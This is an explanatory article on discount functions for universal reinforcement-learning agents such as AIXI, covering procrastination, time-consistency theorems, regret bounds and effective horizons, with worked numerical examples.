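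One could also start with geometric weights γ^t, for which a best policy always exists, and let γ approach 1. With any fixed γ below 1, the agent eventually takes the single reward, as it does in the stopping environment, but it waits longer the closer γ is to 1. It chooses b at about cycle 1/√(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99999, this is cycle 317, with a reward of 0.997. In the limit it never chooses b. Hutter concludes that one must either fix γ below 1 in advance or use higher-order terms to separate policies that have the same average. He asks how one would fix γ. The next term here is the total reward, (k − 1)/k, so the higher-order terms do not give a best policy either.

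The remaining idea is to accept a nearly optimal policy. If the agent accepts anything within 0.01 of the upper bound, it can plan to choose b in cycle 100 and earn 0.99. This works better than the other attempts, but the agent must also keep to its choice. In cycle 100, waiting until cycle 200 is also within 0.01 of the bound, as is every later plan, so an agent that picks any acceptable plan in each cycle can still wait for ever. Requiring the agent to take the reward as soon as it is good enough would prevent this, but the margin of 0.01 would then be an arbitrary number that determines how long the agent waits, much as m or γ did.

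Lattimore and Hutter warn that in other environments not even a nearly optimal policy exists. If the agent can take only one holiday and all rewards count equally, s cycles of work earn a total reward of s². Each policy has a finite value, but the values have no upper bound, so no policy comes within any finite margin of the best possible value.

### Would AIXI learn to procrastinate?

All of this concerns AIμ, which knows the rules from the start. Hutter wrote that AIXI "(probably) fails" too, but he gave a sketch rather than a proof. In his sketch, AIXI tries working and resting for a while, until the programs that describe the holiday rule dominate its mixture. It then works endlessly, as AIμ does. Its early ignorance might bring it a few rewards before then.

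He nevertheless conjectured that letting the horizon go to infinity leads to correct behaviour in environments he called weakly separable, which are roughly those where the agent can treat distant parts of time separately. In the holiday environment, by contrast, a stretch of work can affect rewards arbitrarily far in the future.

The conjecture is hard to assess because Hutter used the term "weakly separable" loosely. One of the properties he listed under weak separability is farsightedness, which means that the best action in each cycle has a limit as the horizon grows. The holiday environment has this property, and Hutter cited it as an example in which the limit makes no sense. If farsightedness alone made an environment weakly separable, this example would refute the conjecture. He suggested that the environment may violate one of the other conditions, but he didn't say which.

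There seems to be no published proof of a more exact version. The nearest results are about agents that discount. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) cites a theorem that if some policy eventually does as well as possible in every environment of a class, then AIXI does so too. The question is then whether such a policy exists. The paper also proves that for some very far-sighted discount functions, no policy learns to act optimally in all computable environments, even if it is allowed to keep making mistakes in a share of cycles that shrinks to zero. Hutter's conjecture is about a narrower class of environments, so this result doesn't refute it, but it gives no reason to expect learning to become easier as the weights become more equal.

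### Procrastination through trust

Eliezer Yudkowsky's procrastination paradox looks similar but has a different cause. It comes from research on how an agent can trust its successors, a problem that Fallenstein and Soares's *Vingean Reflection* poses for successors far more intelligent than the agent itself. In the paradox there is one agent for each time step, and each gets a utility of 1 if it or any later agent presses a button. An agent presses only if it cannot prove that a later one will. It reasons that the next agent will either press the button or have a proof that someone after it will, and it trusts that proof, so it doesn't press. Every agent reasons this way, so none presses. Waiting never increases the utility here, and best policies exist because pressing at any time earns the full 1. The agents fail because they falsely believe that a later agent will press, and each relies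 on the next to justify that belief, without end. AIμ in Hutter's examples believes nothing false about its environment. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* reproduces the failure with probabilities in place of proofs, showing that all the agents can be certain that someone will press the button although none of them does. The post also reports a suggestion that might help, which is to allow only utility functions on which sufficiently late actions have little effect, the same kind of continuity that summable weights provide.

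## Which discount functions let an agent keep to its plans?

If the discount weights have a finite sum, an agent has a best plan in every cycle, but the best plan in cycle 30 may contradict the one from cycle 1. An agent is certain to keep to its plans only if the relative weights of future cycles stay the same as time passes. Fixed lifetimes, geometric discounting and power discounting meet this condition. The receding horizon and hyperbolic discounting, a common model of human impatience, do not.

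### A preference that reverses

Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days. Thirty days later, when they can have $100 today or $110 tomorrow, they take the $100. Lattimore and Hutter use this example in their 2011 paper and credit it to a 1994 study by Green, Fristoe and Myerson.

Hyperbolic discounting produces the same reversal. Suppose that a payment s days away has the weight 1/(1 + κs), with κ = 0.2.

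| Day of the comparison | Value of $100 on day 30 | Value of $110 on day 31 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100/7 = 14.3 | 110/7.2 = 15.3 | $110 |
| 25 | 100/2 = 50 | 110/2.2 = 50 | neither |
| 30 | 100/1 = 100 | 110/1.2 = 91.7 | $100 |

The person has learned nothing new between day 0 and day 30, and the payments are the same. The preference reverses because the discount curve falls steeply at first and then flattens. When the payments are a month away, one more day of delay lowers the weight by about 3%, and an extra 10% in money more than makes up for that. When the $100 is available immediately, one day of delay lowers the weight by about 17%, which is more than the extra 10% can make up for.

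With geometric weights, each extra day of delay multiplies the weight by the same factor γ. The person prefers the $110 if 110γ is greater than 100, or γ is above about 0.909. The comparison is the same on day 0 as on day 30, so the preference cannot reverse.

### The condition for consistency

Lattimore and Hutter's definition compares the weights that an agent uses in two cycles, j and k. The agent is time-consistent if, in every environment, both sets of weights make the same policies optimal from the later cycle onward. The definition compares all the optimal policies, so breaking a tie differently on another occasion doesn't make an agent inconsistent.

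Their main theorem is that an agent is time-consistent exactly when, for each cycle k, there is a positive number α_k such that

d_t^k = α_k · d_t^1 for all t ≥ k.

In other words, the weights in cycle k are the old weights from cycle 1, all multiplied by the same number.

It is easy to show that this condition is sufficient. Suppose that in cycle 1 the agent plans what it will do after some history h that ends just before cycle k. The history already contains the earlier rewards, so the plan only has to maximise the expected value of

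d_k^1 r_k + d_(k+1)^1 r_(k+1) + d_(k+2)^1 r_(k+2) + …

When the agent reaches cycle k, it maximises the same sum multiplied by α_k. Multiplying every policy's value by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of the policies, so the policies that were best in the plan are still best. The number has to be positive because zero would make the agent indifferent between all policies and a negative number would reverse the ranking.

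The same argument applies to AIXI even though its beliefs change, because its plan already includes a response to everything it might observe.

Lattimore and Hutter show that the condition is also necessary by constructing an environment in which any agent that violates it breaks a plan. Nothing the agent does before cycle k matters. In cycle k it chooses between a reward of r in cycle t1 and a reward of 1 in cycle t2, where k ≤ t1 < t2. All other rewards are zero.

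Suppose first that some cycle has a weight of zero in one list and a positive weight in the other. Let t2 be that cycle and set r = 0, so that the agent chooses between a reward of 1 in cycle t2 and no reward. The agent is indifferent under the list that gives t2 zero weight, but prefers the reward under the other. The two lists therefore make different policies optimal, and the agent is inconsistent.

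We can now assume that both lists give positive weight to the same cycles. In cycle 1 the agent prefers the earlier reward if r · d_t1^1 > d_t2^1, which is the same as

r > d_t2^1 / d_t1^1.

In cycle k it prefers the earlier reward if

r > d_t2^k / d_t1^k.

If the weights in cycle k are not a multiple of those in cycle 1, the two ratios on the right differ for some pair of cycles t1 and t2. Setting r halfway between the ratios makes the agent prefer one reward in cycle 1 and the other in cycle k. This contradicts consistency, so the weights must be proportional. (If the weights increase with time, r may come out greater than 1, which is not a permitted reward. Dividing both rewards by r solves this.)

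The choice between $100 and $110 is an example of this environment. With κ = 0.2, the ratio of the weights for day 31 and day 30 is 0.972 on day 0 and 0.833 on day 30. The ratio of the payments, 100/110 = 0.909, lies between them, so the preference reverses. If the earlier payment were $80, the ratio of the payments would be 0.727 and the person would wait for the $110 on either day. If it were $108, the ratio would be 0.982 and the person would take the $108 on either day. An inconsistent discount function therefore leads to a broken plan only when the ratio of the rewards lies between the two ratios of the weights.

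The theorem also shows that we can construct every consistent discount function by choosing any list of weights for cycle 1 and using it, up to a common factor, for the rest of the agent's life.

However, an agent can break its plans if its rate of geometric discounting changes as it ages. Suppose an agent uses γ = 0.9 until cycle 9 and γ = 0.99 from cycle 10, and that in cycle 20 it can take a reward of 0.95 immediately or wait one cycle for a reward of 1. In cycle 1 it plans to take the 0.95, because it values the later reward at only 0.9 relative to a reward in cycle 20. By cycle 20 it has become more patient and values the later reward at 0.99, so it breaks its plan and waits.

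### Why sliding weights must be geometric

The theorem extends an older result from economics. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) studied a person who plans how to consume a fixed stock over a period and can reconsider the plan at any moment. He showed that when the weight depends only on the delay, the person will keep to the plan only if the discounting is geometric.

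This follows from the theorem in a few lines. Write w(s) for the weight of a reward that is s cycles away, so that d_t^k = w(t − k). In cycle 2 the condition for consistency is

w(t − 2) = α_2 · w(t − 1) for all t ≥ 2.

If we set s = t − 2 and γ = 1/α_2, this becomes w(s + 1) = γ · w(s). Each cycle of delay multiplies the weight by γ, so w(s) = γ^s · w(0), which is geometric discounting. The weights have a finite sum if γ is less than 1, and all rewards count equally if γ = 1.

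Strotz explained the result with an example in which a person decides in 1956 how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958. If the relative importance of the two years is still the same in 1957, the person will make the same decision. In his continuous model, the plan depends on the rate at which the weight falls at each date. A later decision leads to the same plan only if this rate is the same at every delay, which is true only of exponential weights, the continuous form of geometric weights. He called this the "harmony case". With hyperbolic weights and κ = 0.2, the rate is 20% a day at first but only about 3% a day after a month.

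The one borderline case is the agent that counts only its current reward. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) restates Strotz's result for reinforcement learning and allows γ = 0, which describes this agent if we take 0^0 to be 1. Lattimore and Hutter's definition excludes it, because the agent doesn't care in cycle 1 what it does in cycle 2, but does care once it reaches cycle 2. The disagreement is only about definitions, since an agent that never cares about the next cycle has no real plan to break.

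Strotz's result restricts only the weights that depend on the delay, so weights can still depend on the date. He gave the example of drinking champagne on 26 September. He might give this pleasure more weight as the day approaches, which is an effect of the delay, or he might give it a high weight all along because that day is his birthday, which is an effect of the date. Strotz put the effects of the date into the utility function, where they could take any form.

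Economists have often forgotten this restriction, according to Strulik (2017), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and the Time-Consistent Solution of Three Canonical Environmental Problems*. Many came to believe that any discounting other than exponential must be inconsistent. As a counterexample, Strulik uses the weights

((1 + αt_0)/(1 + αt))^β,

where t_0 is the date of the decision and t the date of the reward. These weights fall hyperbolically, but the date of the decision appears only in the numerator. It multiplies all the weights by the same number, just as α_k does in the theorem. If α = 1 and time starts at 0, these are the weights of power discounting, scaled so that the current reward has weight 1.

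Drouhin (2017), in *Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency*, proves a similar theorem for a person who decides how much to consume and save in continuous time. The person is consistent exactly when the utility of consumption is the product of two factors, one that depends only on the decision date and one that doesn't depend on it. The theorem also covers people whose tastes change with age, because the second factor can depend on both the amount and the date of consumption.

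### Which options are consistent

The table applies the theorem to the main discount functions. For those that are time-inconsistent, it shows why the weights in cycle k are not a multiple of those in cycle 1.

| Option | Weight d_t^k for t ≥ k | Time-consistent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | 1 if t ≤ m, otherwise 0 | yes | The end date never moves, so α_k = 1. |
| Receding horizon, H > 1 | 1 if t ≤ k + H − 1, otherwise 0 | no | Cycle H + 1 has weight 0 in cycle 1 and weight 1 in cycle 2. |
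| Geometric | γ^t | yes | α_k = 1. If we write the weights as γ^(t−k), then α_k = γ^(1−k). |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + κ(t − k))^β | no | The ratio of the weights in cycle k to those in cycle 1 changes with t. |
| Power | t^(−β) | yes | The weights depend only on t, so α_k = 1. |
| No discounting | 1 | yes, where a best policy exists | All the weights are equal, so α_k = 1. |

Subgeometric and universal weights are also consistent, because they depend only on the cycle t. Any discounting that is age-dependent in this sense is consistent.

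The qualification in the last row of the table is necessary because the theorem assumes that a best policy exists, and with equal weights there may not be one.

### Hyperbolic and power discounting

With κ = 1, hyperbolic and power discounting start with identical weights. In cycle 1, the hyperbolic weight of cycle t is

1/(1 + (t − 1))^β = t^(−β),

which is also the power weight. As the agent ages, however, the hyperbolic curve moves along with it, so the current reward always has weight 1 and the next one always has weight 2^(−β). The power curve stays where it is, and the agent moves along it into the flatter part.

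Suppose β = 2 and each agent can take a reward of 0.5 in cycle 10 or wait for a reward of 1 in cycle 11.

| Agent | Cycle of the comparison | Value of 0.5 in cycle 10 | Value of 1 in cycle 11 | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic | 1 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | wait |
| Power | 1 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | wait |
| Hyperbolic | 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | take 0.5 |
| Power | 10 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | wait |

We couldn't tell the two agents apart by asking about their preferences in cycle 1. Both would take a reward of 0.5 now over 1 in the next cycle, and would prefer 1 in cycle 11 to 0.5 in cycle 10. These answers look like the human preference reversal, but only the hyperbolic agent will change its mind when cycle 10 arrives.

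This makes much of the evidence about people ambiguous. The journal version of Lattimore and Hutter's paper replaces the $100 and $110 example with one in which many people prefer $50 in three years and three weeks to $20 in three years, but prefer $20 now to $50 in three weeks. If both questions are asked on the same day, an agent with consistent weights could give both answers, so they do not show that anyone will break a plan.

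Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties that economists often treat as one. Preferences are stationary if, on any given day, delaying two payments equally doesn't change the choice between them. They are time-invariant if they depend only on the delay from the day of the decision. The third property is time consistency, and Halevy proves that any two of the three imply the other. Sliding weights are time-invariant by definition, so they are consistent only if they are also stationary, which again means geometric. Power weights are consistent but neither time-invariant nor stationary.

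Some economists use "time consistency" to mean the combination of time invariance and stationarity. Millner and Heal (2018) point out that these two properties together imply time consistency, but that time consistency implies neither of them. The post *Time consistency and stationarity* argues that consistency has some intuitive appeal but stationarity has none. It describes a person whose preference about having wine on day 10 is not stationary, but who still agrees with their future self about that day, so they don't break any plan.

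Halevy tested these properties on first-year economics students. They chose between a payment of $10 or $100 and a similar amount a week later, both when the earlier payment was immediate and when it was four weeks away. Four weeks later they chose again, with the earlier payment now immediate. Of the 117 students in the main analysis, more than half were time-consistent, but only about three-quarters of these had stationary preferences. About half of the inconsistent students had stationary preferences.

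So a reversal between answers given on the same day poorly predicts who will change their mind. The experiment shows that sliding hyperbolic weights are too simple a model for many of these students, but it used small amounts and delays of a few weeks, so it doesn't show how people would choose over years.

### Small inconsistencies cause small losses

The theorem divides discount functions into consistent and inconsistent ones, but a computer that rounds the weights will almost never keep them exactly proportional. Lattimore and Hutter therefore prove a second theorem, which bounds how much an agent can lose if its weights change only a little from one cycle to the next.

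They consider an agent that follows the best plan under its current weights in each cycle and doesn't expect the weights to change. Its regret is the value it would have received by keeping to the best plan from cycle 1, minus the value it actually receives, both calculated with the weights of cycle 1. The change in the weights between cycles k and k + 1 is

Δ_k = Σ_(t ≥ k+1) |d_t^k − d_t^(k+1)|.

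The theorem states that, for any ε > 0,

regret ≤ ε + Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_(T−1),

where T is the first cycle from which the remaining rewards are worth at most ε to the agent in cycle 1, whatever policy it follows.

In each cycle, the agent takes the first step of a plan that is best under its current weights, so the step loses no value by those weights. Then the weights change. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, this changes the difference in value between any two policies by at most Δ_k. Before cycle T, these changes are the only source of loss, so the total loss up to then is at most their sum. From cycle T on, the agent can lose at most ε, whatever it does.

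The bound is very small for rounding errors. Suppose an agent uses the weights 0.9^t but recalculates them in each cycle, with an error of up to one part in a million in each weight. The changes Δ_k then add up to at most 0.00016 over the agent's whole life, while a reward of 1 in every cycle would be worth about 9.

The bound is useful only if the weights are on a common scale. If we write the same weights as 0.9^(t−k), they all grow by the same factor each cycle, which doesn't affect the agent's choices. Each Δ_k is then 1, so the bound guarantees nothing, even though the agent is perfectly consistent.

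The theorem also covers agents that can look only N cycles ahead because a longer search would take too much computation. Such an agent uses consistent weights for the cycles it can see and zero for the rest. Each time it moves forward one cycle, it can see one more, and Δ_k is the weight of that new cycle. Its regret is therefore at most the total weight of cycles N + 1 to 2N.

| Weights | Bound for N = 50 | Bound for N = 100 |
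|---|---|---|
| Geometric, 0.9^t | 0.046 | 0.00024 |
| Power, t^(−2) | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| Receding horizon, all weights 1 | 50 | 100 |

For any consistent weights with a finite sum, the bound approaches zero as N grows, quickly for geometric weights and slowly for power weights. For a receding horizon, the bound guarantees nothing, because it equals the largest total reward the agent could count in cycle 1.

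These bounds use the shortened weights of cycle 1. Counting the rewards beyond cycle N as well can increase the loss by at most the total weight of those cycles. For the geometric agent with N = 50, this adds at most 0.046.

Measuring value from cycle 1 matters more under power discounting. With the weights t^(−2), an agent in cycle 1000 that looks 50 cycles ahead considers only about 5% of the remaining weight. Its mistakes then lose little value as measured from cycle 1, because such late rewards have almost no weight, but they may lose a lot as measured from cycle 1000.

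Lattimore and Hutter also show that the bound is tight, meaning that an agent can lose almost as much as the bound allows. Their example works for any number of cycles. In a version with 12 cycles, the agent never gives weight to its current reward. In cycles 1 to 10, it gives a weight of 1 to every later cycle up to and including cycle 11. In cycle 11, it gives a weight of 0.01 to cycle 12 and ignores everything else.

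From cycle 2 on, the agent can wait, which gives no reward, or settle for a steady reward until cycle 11. The reward is 0.99 per cycle if it settles in cycle 2, 0.9999 if it settles in cycle 3, and slightly more each time it waits. In cycle 1 it plans to settle in cycle 2, which would give it 0.99 in each of ten cycles, or 9.9 in total. But in cycle 2 it no longer counts that cycle's reward, so it sees no loss in waiting one more cycle and a slight gain in later rewards. It therefore waits, and does the same in every cycle up to cycle 10. In cycle 11 it again ignores the current reward and chooses a reward of 0.01 in cycle 12, a cycle that had no weight in cycle 1. By the weights of cycle 1, it has lost all 9.9, just under the bound of 10.02.

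This contrived example shows that no smaller bound of this form holds for all discount functions, but it doesn't suggest that inconsistent agents usually lose this much. The result also assumes that the agent expects to follow its current plan. An agent that knows its weights will change could account for its later choices when planning.

### Harmless inconsistency and consistent mistakes

In the main theorem, an agent is time-consistent only if it keeps its plans in every environment, so an inconsistent agent may still keep all its plans in a particular one. In pure prediction, for example, an agent makes the same guess with any positive discount weights.

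Some inconsistent agents keep to their plans even in the stopping environment. One example is an agent with hyperbolic weights, κ = 0.01 and β = 1. In cycle 1 it plans to stop in cycle 10, where the reward is 10/11. This remains its best option in each later cycle up to cycle 10, when it stops. The agent gives the next cycle about 1% less weight than the current one, and by cycle 10 this is more than the gain from waiting.

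Simulations by Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, also suggest that an agent's time inconsistency may not show in its actions. They ran an approximation of AIμ with hyperbolic weights in a small environment, using eleven values of κ. The agent departed from its plans at only one value. Their test compared each action only with the previous cycle's plan, so it could have missed departures from older plans.

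A consistent agent can still have very bad goals, because the theorem doesn't restrict the weights the agent uses in cycle 1. An agent that counts only the reward from every seventh cycle is consistent, and so is one with γ = 0.1, which always prefers a reward of 0.11 now to a reward of 1 in the next cycle.

Strulik gives a more realistic example, in which a planner decides how much of a renewable resource to harvest each year. With exponential discounting at a rate above the resource's maximum growth rate, the best plan runs the stock down towards extinction. With Strulik's consistent hyperbolic weights, the discount rate falls towards zero over time, and the harvest approaches the largest yield that the resource can sustain. Both planners keep to their plans, and the outcomes differ even if both kinds of weights give the same initial value to a constant stream of benefits.

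## How far ahead does a discounting agent look, and can the distance grow?

A time-consistent agent can still be too short-sighted for its task. If the discount weights have a finite sum, very late rewards hardly count, so the agent behaves almost as if it had an end date. That date stays the same number of cycles away throughout the agent's life under geometric discounting, but moves further away as the agent ages under power discounting.

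### Measuring the distance

Hutter defines the effective horizon in cycle k as the smallest number of cycles after which at most half of the remaining weight is left:

h_k = min { h ≥ 0 : Γ_(k+h) ≤ ½ Γ_k }.

If exactly half of the total discount weight from cycle k onward is left after the next h_k cycles, a reward of 1 in each of those cycles is worth as much as a reward of 1 in every cycle after them.

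Leike allows any share ε in place of one half:

H_k(ε) = min { h : Γ_(k+h) / Γ_k ≤ ε }.

With ε = 0.01, the horizon covers at least 99% of the remaining weight. Since no reward exceeds 1, an agent that ignores rewards beyond the horizon misjudges a policy's value by at most 0.01.

Hutter also uses what he calls the quasi-horizon, Γ_k/γ_k. It is the number of cycles the remaining weight would last if every cycle used as much as the current one. Its inverse, γ_k/Γ_k, is the current reward's share of the remaining weight.

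For geometric weights, Γ_k = γ^k/(1 − γ), so Γ_(k+h)/Γ_k = γ^h. The age k cancels out, and half the weight is left after

h = ln 2 / ln(1/γ)

cycles. Rounded up, this is 14 cycles for γ = 0.95 and 69 for γ = 0.99. To cover 99% of the weight, the agent would have to look 90 or 459 cycles ahead. (In the introduction to his 2006 paper, Hutter gives the horizon as roughly ln(1/γ), which would shrink as γ approaches 1. The table in the same paper has the correct formula.)

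Hutter writes that an agent with γ = 0.95 cannot or will not plan further than about 10 to 20 cycles ahead. This is a fair rule of thumb, but the effective horizon isn't a cut-off. The same agent would prefer a reward of 1 received 100 cycles from now to a reward of 0.005 now.

### Horizons that grow

The weights 1/(k(k+1)) are almost the same as power weights with β = 2, but their sums are easier to calculate. Each weight equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), so the sum from cycle k onward, Γ_k, cancels down to 1/k. Half of this is left when 1/(k+h) = 1/(2k), which gives h = k. An agent therefore has an effective horizon of 100 cycles in cycle 100 and 10,000 cycles in cycle 10,000.

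For power weights k^(−β), the remaining weight is approximately k^(1−β)/(β − 1). It halves when (k+h)/k = 2^(1/(β−1)), so the horizon h is about (2^(1/(β−1)) − 1) · k. The horizon is again proportional to age, and β determines the ratio.

The weights 1/(k ln² k), which start in cycle 2, fall only slightly faster than the harmonic weights 1/k, whose sum is infinite. For these weights, Γ_k is about 1/ln k. The logarithm doubles between cycle k and cycle k², so Γ roughly halves over that span and the horizon is about k².

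| Weight γ_k | Effective horizon | Quasi-horizon | Effective horizon in cycle 100 | Effective horizon in cycle 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime, m = 20,000 | (m − k + 1)/2 | m − k + 1 | 9,951 | 5,001 |
| Geometric, 0.95^k | 13.5 | 20 | 14 | 14 |
| Geometric, 0.99^k | 69 | 100 | 69 | 69 |
| Subgeometric, e^(−√k)/√k | about 1.39√k + 0.48 | about 2√k | about 14 | about 139 |
| 1/(k(k+1)) | k | k + 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
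| Power, k^(−1.5) | about 3k | about 2k | about 300 | about 30,000 |
| Near-harmonic, 1/(k ln² k) | about k² | about k ln k | about 10,000 | about 100 million |

(For the subgeometric weights, Leike's table gives a first term half as large. Solving √(k+h) = √k + ln 2 gives the value here.)

Some discount functions never produce a growing horizon. An agent with sliding weights, whether geometric or hyperbolic, always looks equally far ahead. The horizon also stays bounded if each weight is at most λ times the one before, for some λ below 1, because then Γ_(k+h) is at most λ^h · Γ_k. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) studies a universal agent that does not learn a model of its environment. It extends its results to general discounting only for weights that fall faster than geometric ones, so its theorems don't cover power discounting.

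A growing horizon can change what an agent chooses. Suppose it can have a reward of 1 in each of the next 50 cycles and nothing afterwards, or nothing for 50 cycles and then a reward of 1 in every cycle. With γ = 0.95, the next 50 cycles always have 92% of the remaining weight, so the agent takes the early rewards at any age. With weights 1/(k(k+1)), the next 50 cycles have a share of 50/(k + 50), which is 83% in cycle 10 but only 20% in cycle 200. This agent takes the early rewards if it chooses before cycle 50 and waits if it chooses after that. This doesn't contradict any earlier plan, because the weight of a cycle depends only on its number.

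### Age instead of a fixed time scale

With geometric discounting, the designer chooses γ instead of a lifetime m or a number of steps H. Hutter objected in 2000 that this "is no real solution", because γ brings in an effective horizon of its own. He later added that 1/(1 − γ) is a new arbitrary time scale. For any such horizon, some task needs a longer one. In his example, a horizon of 5 is enough for tic-tac-toe but definitely not for chess.

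Raising γ as the agent ages would lengthen the horizon, but it could make the agent break its plans. Power discounting also lengthens the horizon, but without this problem. With weights 1/(k(k+1)), the next reward has k/(k+2) times the weight of the current one. This ratio is 0.9 in cycle 18, 0.99 in cycle 198 and 0.999 in cycle 1,998, so the agent becomes more patient as it ages.

Hutter argues for a horizon proportional to the agent's age because nobody then has to choose a number of cycles in advance. The horizon eventually exceeds whatever length of plan a task requires. A growing horizon also helps the agent learn, since it keeps giving the agent a reason to explore.

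He also appeals to human behaviour, observing that people aged k years seem to plan for no more than perhaps the next k years. Lattimore and Hutter also mention that people become less short-sighted as they grow older. Neither paper supports the comparison with data, and it becomes less plausible late in life. A person of 80 has good reason to plan for fewer than 80 more years, as an agent nearing the end of a fixed lifetime would. How people plan also doesn't settle how an agent without a known lifespan should plan.

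Hutter thought a horizon proportional to age might serve all practical needs, but he was uncomfortable on theoretical grounds with limiting the agent's foresight from the start.

### The universal discount

Some computable weights give horizons much longer than k². With weights 1/(k · ln k · (ln ln k)²), the horizon is about k^(ln k), or roughly 1.6 billion cycles in cycle 100, and adding further logarithms to the weights would lengthen it again. No computable discount function gives the longest horizon, but Hutter proposed an incomputable one whose horizon is longer than any of theirs. It gives cycle k the weight 2^(−K(k)), where K(k) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints k.

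The programs must be self-delimiting, meaning that no program is the beginning of another. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* explains that the weights then add up to at most 1. The weight is at most 1/k for most k, and at least a constant times 1/(k log² k) for every k, so a typical cycle's weight is similar to its weight under near-harmonic discounting. The horizon is longer than under near-harmonic discounting because some enormous numbers have very short programs.

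Andreev (2017), in *Busy beavers and Kolmogorov complexity*, compares several functions that grow faster than any computable function. One of them gives, for each n, the point after which the remaining weight is less than 2^(−n). To see why it grows so fast, take any increasing computable function f, such as f(n) = 2^(2^n). A program that prints f(n) needs only the instructions for f and the number n, so

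K(f(n)) ≤ 2 log₂ n + c

for some constant c. The weight of cycle f(n) is therefore at least 2^(−c)/n². For large n this is much more than 2^(−n), so the remaining weight cannot fall below 2^(−n) until after cycle f(n). If c were 10, for example, cycle 2^(2^30) would have a weight of at least about one in 920,000, although its number has more than 300 million digits. The comparison value 2^(−30) is less than one in a billion.

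It follows that no computable function can bound the effective horizon. Suppose some increasing computable function g did, so that at least half of the weight remaining in any cycle k was used up by cycle g(k). If we started in cycle 1 and applied g n times, we would reach a cycle where the remaining weight had halved at least n times and so was at most 2^(−n). We could compute this cycle from n, which contradicts the previous result. Hutter describes the horizon as growing faster than any computable function. The proof here shows something slightly weaker, that the horizon exceeds any computable bound in infinitely many cycles, but not necessarily in all of them.

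According to *Prefix and plain Kolmogorov complexity characterizations of 2-randomness* (2013), the weight that any computable discount function with a finite sum leaves after cycle k is at most a constant times the weight that the universal discount leaves. The constant depends on the function but not on k.

Hutter favours the universal discount because it can imitate the others. He treats 2^(−K(k)) as an upper limit on the reward that the environment may give in cycle k. If the environment gives at most c · 0.9^k, for a small enough constant c, it stays within this limit, and an agent that adds up the rewards behaves like a geometric discounter with γ = 0.9. The same method works for any computable weights with a finite sum. A limit of 0.9^k can't imitate all of these discounts, because rewards of c/k² would eventually exceed it, however small c was.

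The imitation is harder if the agent itself multiplies each reward by 2^(−K(k)), because the environment would then have to cancel that factor exactly, and no program can compute it. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* notes that K can only be approximated from above. We can search for ever shorter programs that print k, but in general we can't tell when we have found the shortest. Leike's thesis assumes a computable discount function throughout, so its results don't cover the universal discount.

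The weights also depend on the universal machine that runs the programs. If a different machine shortens the program for k by 20 bits, the weight of cycle k becomes about a million times larger. AIXI already needs a universal machine for its prior, so the designer doesn't have to choose another one. But the choice of machine now affects the agent's goals as well as its beliefs.

The universal discount also makes the agent favour cycles whose numbers are easy to describe. Most 1,000-digit numbers have no program shorter than about 3,300 bits, but 2^(2^16) has a short one. The agent therefore gives more weight to a reward in cycle 2^(2^16) than to one in a typical cycle with a 1,000-digit number, even though the second reward comes far sooner. It would keep to plans based on this preference, but it is hard to see why anyone would want an agent to have it.

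In his 2006 paper, Hutter recommended a simpler option, quadratic discounting with weights 1/k², because it needs no artificial time scale and has a special place in his theorems on discounted value and average reward.

### Discounted value and average reward

Let U_m be the average of the first m rewards, and let V_k be the discounted value of the rewards from cycle k onward, divided by Γ_k as usual. Hutter asked whether U_m and V_k approach the same number as m and k grow. He proved three results for weights that never increase:

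- If the quasi-horizon grows at least in proportion to k and U_m approaches a limit, then V_k approaches the same limit.
- If the quasi-horizon grows at most in proportion to k and V_k approaches a limit, then U_m approaches the same limit.
- If both limits exist, they are equal, however the quasi-horizon behaves.

Power discounting satisfies the conditions of both one-way results, so each limit exists exactly when the other does. Geometric discounting satisfies only the condition for inferring that the limit of U_m exists from the existence of the limit of V_k, and near-harmonic discounting satisfies only the condition for the converse.

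The proof that average reward determines discounted value rewrites V_k in terms of averages. Let δ_j = γ_j − γ_(j+1), which is never negative because the weights never increase. Adding up δ_j from j = i onward gives γ_i, so

V_k = (1/Γ_k) · Σ_(j ≥ k) δ_j · [ j U_j − (k − 1) U_(k−1) ].

The bracket is the sum of the rewards from cycle k to cycle j. If every average from U_(k−1) onward is within η of α, then V_k is within (1 + 2kγ_k/Γ_k) · η of α. With weights 1/(k(k+1)), kγ_k/Γ_k is less than 1, so the error in V_k is less than 3η and tends to zero as the averages converge to α. With geometric weights, kγ_k/Γ_k = (1 − γ)k, which grows without limit, so the bound becomes useless.

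With geometric discounting, V_k can fail to converge even when the average reward does. For example, if the rewards are 1, 0, 1, 0, …, their average approaches 1/2. With γ = 0.9, V_k is 1/(1 + γ) = 0.526 whenever the current reward is 1 and γ/(1 + γ) = 0.474 whenever it is 0. It never settles, because the current reward always has a tenth of the weight. With weights 1/(k(k+1)), V_k converges to 1/2. It is 0.693 in cycle 1 and 0.386 in cycle 2, but 0.502 in cycle 101 and 0.498 in cycle 102.

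For the opposite direction, Hutter uses his sequence of 1s and 0s in runs of doubling length, whose average doesn't converge. With weights 1/(k(k+1)), V_k doesn't converge either. A run of 1s that starts in cycle k lasts through cycle 2k − 1 and has half the remaining weight. Together, that run and all later runs of 1s have exactly 2/3 of it. A near-harmonic agent has a horizon of about k², which covers more and more runs as k grows, so V_k approaches 1/2 even though the average has no limit. V_k converges slowly and is still about 0.525 in cycle 1,024.

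| Rewards | Average U_m | V_k with γ = 0.9 | V_k with 1/(k(k+1)) | V_k with 1/(k ln² k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | approaches 1/2 | 0.526 and 0.474 in turn | approaches 1/2 | approaches 1/2 |
| Runs of length 1, 2, 3, 4, … | approaches 1/2 | moves between nearly 0 and nearly 1 | approaches 1/2 | approaches 1/2 |
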